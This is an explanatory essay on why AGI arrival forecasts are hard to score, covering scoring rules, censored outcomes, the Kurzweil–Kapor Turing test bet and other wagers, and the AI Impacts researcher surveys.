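# Why predictions that AGI will arrive between 2022 and 2060 are hard to check

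## What it takes to check a forecast of human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work. Predicted dates for its arrival range from years already past to 2060 and beyond, and there is no settled way to tell which forecasters are good. Someone who forecasts AGI gets only one try, may wait decades for the result, and may then find that people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A weather forecaster is easier to judge because she makes a new forecast every day and learns the next day whether it rained, which people rarely dispute.

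### Timelines and medians

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full timeline gives a probability for every year, and adding these up gives a curve F(t), the probability that AGI has arrived by time t. People usually quote the *median date*, where this curve crosses 50%, but that number leaves out most of the forecast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, has published his full probability distribution for when AI will equal or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. According to *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), the single most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this forecast as "four years" because almost everyone would hear "between three and five", while Kokotajlo puts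 10% on arrival within one year and another 10% on a wait of more than 25 years.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the group's old most-likely year with a different quantity, a newer model output based on median settings, and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, and by January 2026 it was December 2030.

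Two people can also share a median but give very different probabilities that AGI will arrive by other dates. Suppose that at the end of 2022 one person's median is the end of 2040, and they think AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. Another person is sure it will arrive between 2036 and 2045, with each year equally likely, so their median is also the end of 2040. The first person gives about a 14% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and the second gives zero, so the same news would affect their forecasts very differently.

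A median date that passes without AGI does not refute the forecaster, who gave even odds to that outcome. Ord remarks that most people nonetheless treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Such complaints amount to a crude scoring method that checks only whether the stated probability fell on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this method gives the same score to any two forecasts on the same side, such as 51% and 99%.

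### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast needs a defined event, a deadline, a judge who rules on what happened, and a scoring rule. The forecaster also has to have stated a probability, and some don't. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to ask what probability the AI company Anthropic attaches to its prediction; some of the wording ("we expect") sounds like more than 50%. The same piece points out that if a company keeps its most powerful systems in house for a while, outside judges with only public evidence may rule late.

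The scoring rule is the part that theory has settled best. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to end a quarrel among meteorologists that had lasted more than half a century, over what scale of goodness to use for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

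Brier score = (p − y)²

and the main alternative is

Logarithmic score = −log(probability given to what actually happened).

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating anything else always gives them a worse expected score. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Plain distance, |p − y|, is not proper, because someone who believes 40% gets the best expected score by stating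 zero.

The two proper rules treat small probabilities differently, and many forecasters give early arrival of AGI a small probability. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% have the same expected penalty because both are off by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the understatement adds about five times as much to the expected penalty as the overstatement, and a forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) draws the same contrast for events with a chance of one in a thousand. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They also note that, of two well-known forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

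A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Forecasters therefore average scores over many questions, which also lets them check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person says "70%" on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about seventy of them. Calibration is only part of skill. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) splits the average Brier score into three parts: a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for distinguishing occasions when the event is likely from those when it is not, and a remainder that depends only on how common the event is. Someone who forecasts the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated but gets no credit for distinguishing between occasions. Measuring calibration or the ability to distinguish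 occasions requires many comparable events, which AGI does not provide.

### Scoring while the event has not happened

Medical statisticians know a version of this problem. When a study ends with some patients still alive, statisticians know only that those patients will die some time after their last observation. Such data are called *right-censored*, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extends the usual scores to them.

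*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can also be applied to AGI forecasts. It cuts off the forecast at the same date, c, as the observations, and combines all the probability assigned to later dates into a single outcome, "not yet". This outcome has probability 1 − F(c), where F(c) is the forecast probability that AGI arrives by c. If AGI has not arrived by then, the logarithmic score is −log(1 − F(c)). The method requires a cut-off that has no hidden connection with the event, which is true of a date fixed in advance.

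When forecasts are scored only on events up to a cut-off date, two forecasts that agree until then and differ afterwards get the same score. Jonkers and colleagues show that no scoring rule can fix this, because the observations are the same whichever forecast is right. They give the example of a study that follows patients for two years, from which nobody can estimate a five-year risk without extrapolating. Similarly, events up to 2026 can test what a person predicted for the years up to 2026, but not what they predicted for the 2040s.

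A worked example shows how little we learn from waiting. Suppose that at the end of 2022, three people's median dates for AGI are the end of 2027, 2040 and 2060. Each thinks that until AGI arrives, its chance of arriving stays the same every year, at about 13% for the first person, 4% for the second and 2% for the third. If the median is m years away, the chance of no AGI after t years is 0.5 to the power t/m. The table gives that chance for the end of 2026 (t = 4) and each person's scores under either ruling (natural logarithms, lower is better).

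| Median | Chance given to no AGI by end of 2026 | Brier, if no AGI | Brier, if AGI | Log score, if no AGI | Log score, if AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 57% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2040 | 86% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1.95 |
| 2060 | 93% | 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 2.65 |

If AGI has not arrived, the forecaster with the 2060 median has done better than the one with the 2027 median, having given that outcome a 93% chance rather than 57%, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. An onlooker who began with equal trust in the two should now put only 62% on the forecaster with the 2060 median. If a judge rules that AGI did arrive, the ratio is 43 to 7, or about 6 to 1, in favor of the forecaster with the 2027 median, and the onlooker's trust in that forecaster should rise to 86%.

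The ruling matters more than the four years of waiting, because changing it from "no" to "yes" shifts the odds between these two people about tenfold. Non-arrival alone would not count 6 to 1 against the 2027 median until about the end of 2037. It is nearly impossible to tell a 2040 median from a 2060 median this way, since four years of non-arrival favor the later date by only 1.08 to 1, and the ratio doesn't reach 2 to 1 until 2057.

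The constant yearly chance is a simplification. Real curves, such as Kokotajlo's, rise to a peak and then trail off, which changes the numbers, but the result still depends on the judge. A disputed ruling is plausible. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing AI should already count as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. Two judges with different bars could look at the same systems in December 2026 and rule in favor of opposite forecasters.

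### Why the ruling is hard to get, and what else is missing

Forecasts of AGI are hard to check because people dispute the definition of AGI, there are no agreed markers of progress toward it, and it is a single event with no past instances to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, covers all three problems in a chapter on validation.

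The RAND chapter should be read with some care because, as the researchers disclose, language models did the primary drafting. They say the drafts contained wrong citations, including some to papers that do not exist, and that they caught these by checking every reference. At least one error seems to have survived. A footnote says Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, but the AI Futures Project's record puts his median at 2028 in February 2025 and at the end of 2029 in August. This error does not affect the argument about validation, which rests mostly on reasoning a reader can check. The chapter's descriptions of older studies are better taken as RAND's account of them.

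Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts. They define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In the large survey of researchers they cite, two stricter definitions gave median forecasts 69 years apart. They also report a deeper objection, that AGI is not a coherent threshold at all, because present systems are expert at some things and poor at others that look easier, and there is no agreed way to combine the domains. They answer that a definition requiring human level at *every* task stays coherent however uneven the systems are. That seems right, but it leaves unclear how far present systems are from AGI. As they concede, a system ahead of humans in 80% of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain.

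More precise wording makes a forecast easier to judge but may make it less relevant to what the forecaster cares about. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside: hikers can plan for entering it, but once inside they cannot say which step took them in. He prefers to forecast the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One reader objected that people would argue for years over whether such milestones had been reached. Ord agreed that they were vague but defended the vagueness. Under a precise test such as "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", he argued, the date would depend on the last 1%, which might include jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs have no bearing on the dangers he wants to plan for. Ord and the reader both have a point,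 and there may be no wording that satisfies both.

If progress markers worked, people could score forecasts of intermediate steps while waiting to see whether AGI arrives. The usual candidates are benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare their systems. Sarma and colleagues describe the history of MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later systems scored so close together in the high 80s that the test was barely useful for ranking them. High scores can also result from test questions leaking into the training data. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time.

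Even a clean and durable test might not help decide between competing forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who think today's methods will lead to AGI and people who think those methods will stall both expect scores to keep rising, so a rising score favors neither view. A marker is useful if the two camps give it clearly different probabilities beforehand. The RAND researchers suggest using performance on tasks that are truly new to the system, but admit that nobody yet knows how to build an evaluation that distinguishes real generalization from clever interpolation.

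Sarma and colleagues write that nobody can evaluate forecasters on their accuracy about AGI, because it has not happened. This is slightly overstated, since forecasts can be scored on the years that have already passed without AGI, though as the three forecasters show, that score can be nearly worthless. According to RAND, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 earlier predictions and found those of experts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters could instead be judged on their calibration on other questions, and superforecasters have proved accurate in earlier tournaments. But calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to a vague one about events decades away, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI.

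Forecasts may also influence what they predict. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent, which speeds up the work, or alarm regulators, who slow it down. The RAND researchers cite Moore's Law as a precedent. The industry adopted this observation about the steady improvement of computer chips as a roadmap, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. The researchers do not measure any such effect for AGI forecasts, so its size is unknown. If the effect is real, it undermines the guarantee behind proper scoring, which assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. If a forecaster's warning of AGI by 2030 led governments to delay it past 2030, she would get a bad score for a forecast that may have been sound when she made it.

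## Dated predictions by individuals, and the bets made on them

Since the 1950s, people have predicted the year human-level AI would arrive, and some of those years have passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to learn from these predictions. It used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute). Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for a machine with abilities comparable to a human's.

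### Turning loose statements into dates

To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, and the median answer from a group of experts. He did not adjust dates for predictions of only superintelligence or of AI slightly below human level, since the list had about as many of one as of the other. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to judge from the surrounding text whether the speaker meant a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or an end date.

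These decisions can change a date by decades. The research group AI Impacts later cleaned the data and reinterpreted the statements. It notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded 50 years apart under Armstrong's method, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year in which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not. This method can also mislead, because someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median prediction was 2030 under Armstrong's method and 2037 under AI Impacts' method.

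Armstrong and Sotala found that experts disagreed widely, with predictions often fifty years apart. They also reported that experts and non-experts expected AI in about the same number of years from when they were writing, and that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked like the rest. They concluded that nobody seemed to have any special skill at predicting AI, which fitted what psychologists know about expertise. Experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost no feedback.

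Armstrong and Sotala also tested two folk beliefs. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. The data did not support this, as only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's life expectancy fell within five years of it. The second is that people always predict AGI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them. They found some support for this belief. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence.

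Even a strong preference for predicting AGI in twenty years would not show that people were being evasive. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* observes that some reasonable forecasts look the same as time passes. Someone who thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, has a median arrival date about 17 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived ten years later and they still give it 4% a year, their median is still about 17 years away. Their two forecasts are consistent, though they could be criticized for learning nothing in those ten years.

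### A spreadsheet error and a selection effect

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which roughly meant unexplained expert judgment. The number of supposed experts was also 62. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and others were counted as experts when they gave no reasons for a prediction and as non-experts when they did.

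Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the overall conclusion still held, because experts still disagreed, many old predictions had still failed, and the psychology was unaffected. The disagreement seems the best of these reasons, because if two experts' dates are fifty years apart, at least one of them is off by 25 years or more. Sarma and colleagues were still citing the original finding about experts and non-experts in 2026, despite the correction.

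When Grace's group sorted predictions made since 2000 by what the predictors worked on, the median was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Armstrong redid his own count and found that 54% of the AGI group's predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of the other AI researchers' predictions. The samples are small (13 and 16 people in the first comparison), and we can't tell from them which group is right. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it.

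AI Impacts also rejected the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 22 years away. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short-range, however good or bad the forecasters were, and shouldn't be expected to match the whole collection. If they do match, people must have changed how far ahead they predict. AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them fairly similar, though the six from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic. So there is some reason to suspect that recent forecasts share the faults of older ones, but less than the original graphs suggested.

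AI Impacts also cut the collection to 65 predictions. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added a few predictions that were missing. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to write an article about it, and AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

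### Four claims, and what anyone can rule on

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects old forecasts and marks them as falsified. Its entry for Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, is fair. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". His prediction is close to a modern definition of AGI and has a deadline, and it was plainly false by 1985.

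The Archive treats the mathematician I. J. Good in the same way, which is a mistake. Good, also writing in 1965, claimed it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. As with a median date that passes, one failure can't refute this claim, and because Good gave no exact probability, we can't tell how much the failure counts against him.

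Elon Musk's forecasts are hard to check because they don't define "smarter." In April 2024 he told an interviewer that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years, which puts the outer date in spring 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the claim as "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025" and grades it as missed. That grade is right if "smarter" means better at every kind of thinking. The Ledger credits Google DeepMind's best system with 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a few teenagers scored higher. But Musk could reply that no living person knows as much about as many subjects as these systems do. Judging that defense, for 2025 or for 2026, requires first deciding which abilities count and how to add them up.

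Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has kept to a predicted date of 2029 for decades. In his 2005 book, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he wrote that "we can expect computers to pass the Turing test" by the end of the 2020s. He thought passing would indicate intelligence indistinguishable from that of humans. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine can tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala cited Kurzweil's prediction as one that anyone could already check as stated. Kurzweil has since widened the claim, although the money is bet on the narrower one about the Turing test. In April 2026 he told a conference that the definition of AGI may be vague but that AGI will certainly arrive by 2029, according to a Seoul newspaper report (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로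 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*).

Some forecasters still publish a date for AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how Benaich will grade this when the year is up. Benaich grades his predictions annually and marked only two of the previous year's ten as fully correct, so the problem is the wording rather than a lack of candor.

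### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

A bet can reduce some of this vagueness, because two people who disagree have to settle in advance what would make one of them pay. Wired's *Long Bets* (2002) introduced a project that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded for this purpose, on the grounds that most pronouncements about the future are "just cheap talk, rarely revisited". The first bet was on Kurzweil's prediction. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none will have, and Kurzweil bet that one will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

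Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or who should judge it. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules for both. A committee runs the test, with one member for each bettor and a third chosen by those two, or by the Long Now Foundation if they can't agree. The committee picks three judges, and three people the judges must not know to compete against the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews.

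The computer then has to pass two tests. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both tests before the end of 2029. He or another committee member can call a session earlier if they raise the money for it.

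In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, released the results of an experiment that seem to favor Kurzweil. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online platform as judges, and gave each five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% that guessing would produce. They picked the language model LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA 23%.

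| | Kurzweil and Kapor's rules | Jones and Bergen's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once |
| Candidates | One computer, three people | One computer, one person |
| Judges | Three, picked by the committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Judge's task | Label all four, then rank them | Pick the human |

The simplest reason the result does not settle the bet is that the committee didn't run the test. The length of the conversation also matters, because a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new, or check whether its stories stay consistent. Jones and Bergen tried a longer chat of 15 minutes with 205 new participants, and judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. This doesn't show that the earlier 73% would keep falling with more time, because the two figures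 come from different models and LLaMa-3.1 stayed at 56%. A setting meant to be difficult for the machine doesn't necessarily help the judges either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish whose researchers had expected language and culture to give the machine away, but judges reached the correct final verdict in 17 of 36 games.

The models in the experiment did well only after the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. This doesn't count against Kurzweil, because the rules of the bet let every candidate invent a life story and don't forbid telling the computer how to behave.

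The published rules also don't explain how to combine results from several trials, although a session has at least three. Suppose each judge independently has a 59% chance of calling the computer human. The computer then fools at least two of the three judges in about 63% of trials. Its chance of passing this half of the test is 95% if it must succeed in only one of three trials, and 25% if it must succeed in all three. The committee will have to choose how to combine the results, and by then its members may know which side each choice favors.

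Both men have representatives on that committee, which is some protection. Kurzweil also showed restraint in 2014, when some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. He found it lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a pass under the bet's rules at 85%. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. The Manifold question pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so part of the gap may reflect doubt that anyone will organize the test and agree on the verdict.

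If Kurzweil wins, it will be weak evidence that AGI has arrived. The rules count a pass as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, but judges took the same model, GPT-4.5, for a human 36% of the time under one set of instructions and 73% under another. They tended to believe that candidates were human if they made small typing errors or didn't know things. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

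### Bets on exams, tasks and the mathematical olympiad

Later bettors mostly avoided the Turing test and chose tasks that are easier to grade. In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of Caplan's midterms by January 2029. About two months later, Caplan gave GPT-4 an A on the same exam. One A wasn't enough to settle the bet, but it left Barnett well ahead with almost six years to go. The bet's wording has held up well because Caplan already graded exams for a living and had a settled idea of what an A was.

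Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a broader bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some are everyday skills, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others are professional, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three require work of the caliber that wins a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. If Brundage loses he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses he gives $2,000, so on money alone Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to make sense.

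This bet is still open, and its terms make it hard to judge. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, but only seven have nothing to do with prizes, so he needs at least one of the other three. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery mattered, but a panel of judges would have to decide within months. Marcus and Brundage avoided defining AGI, but a similar argument could arise over the word "caliber".

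Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps. In 2021 and 2022 they looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed, and chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. An AI did reach that level, so Yudkowsky won the comparison, though both had thought it unlikely. If the figures are taken as 8% and 16%, the result favors Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a 67% probability. If no AI had reached that level, the result would have favored Christiano by only 1.1 to 1.

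Those odds bear on how suddenly AI improves, and someone who expects sudden jumps may still think AGI is far away. Like any progress marker, a settled bet helps to date AGI only if people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late disagreed beforehand about the outcome. Caplan's exams are a poor test because a person can expect AI to get A's in economics by 2029 and still expect AGI in 2060.

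Barnett has bet on both sides. Before he bet on AI progress against Caplan, he and Tamay Besiroglu bet against people who expected AGI soon. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the two would win if at most one event on a list had happened by the end of 2025. The list included a high score on a set of programming problems, an olympiad gold medal, and a robot that can wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed. One of the pair wrote in the discussion there that they would very probably lose. Two benchmark results would be enough for them to lose, even if no robot could yet do the dishes.

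## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Published predictions come disproportionately from people who expect AGI early. A survey avoids part of this problem by putting the same questions to a large group. AI Impacts has run the longest series, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time, its leader, Katja Grace, and her colleagues sent nearly identical questions to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team reworded many of the questions, so the dates from that survey don't fit into the series.

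AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labor* means that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what is adopted.

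| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates of the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, since the previous one had 2,778 respondents.

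### Who answers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023, it wrote to authors from six venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) says the team emailed every author it could find, described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, sent many reminders and paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end of the survey.

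Most of the people invited still didn't reply. In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks might not have opened the survey. Grace's main answer is that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad as everyone else. This is a good answer about risk, but it doesn't show whether the predicted dates are skewed.

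The survey's dates may be slightly later than the field as a whole expects, judging by what is known about the people it missed. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner than other respondents. Portfolio reports that the survey team also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. If company researchers also expect HLMI sooner, including more of them would make the survey's dates earlier.

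### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts divided respondents at random into two groups. It gave one group three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. It gave the other group three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and asked for the probability of HLMI within each.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, known as a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival by year t, and there are n people, the combined forecast is the plain average:

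F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it may not match any researcher's opinion. If half the researchers were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't arrive this century, the average would reach 50% in 2030.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the 2023 data to check how much these steps matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. For example, one person gave a 90% chance to an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

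Averaging has a larger effect, especially far from the middle of the curve. The average for full automation of labor reaches 80% only in 2843, because a minority still give it a low probability centuries from now. Averaging also hides how much researchers disagree. Among those asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, about 15% said 7 years or less and another 15% said 50 years or more. For full automation of labor, about 15% said 20 years or less and another 15% said 200 years or more.

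### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so both groups' answers should lie on roughly the same curve. The table shows the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting.

| | People asked for a number of years | People asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
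| Full automation of labor | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence typically said in 20 years, but those asked how likely it was within 20 years typically said 30%. After fitting and averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) with the first version of the question and 34 years away (2057) with the second. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. The surveys can still be compared because each mixed both versions, but the 2023 survey's combined date of 2047 depends partly on that mixture.

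The form of the question also affects forecasts about familiar jobs. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about automating the work of a retail salesperson. Among people asked for the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. Among people asked for the probability that it would happen by 2043, only about half gave 50% or more. So the vagueness of "human-level AI" can't fully explain the effect.

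### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the predicted dates for the two definitions is much larger. The date for full automation of labor was 75 years later than the date for HLMI in 2016, 104 years later in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Yet full automation of labor should be feasible no later than HLMI, because occupations are made of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too.

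Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between answers to the two questions by arguing that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. This doesn't fit the survey, because AI Impacts told respondents to disregard deployment in both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, but the gap would then come from misreading the question rather than from a difference between the two events.

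Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they note two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference seems too small to matter much. By AI Impacts' method, the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance of full automation of labor doesn't reach even 20% until 2051. If fear of disruption were the only reason for the gap, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science before 2047.

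The order of the questions may matter more. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date, whereas people asked about "every task" may think of ordinary tasks. AI Impacts could test this by dropping the earlier questions for a random half of respondents.

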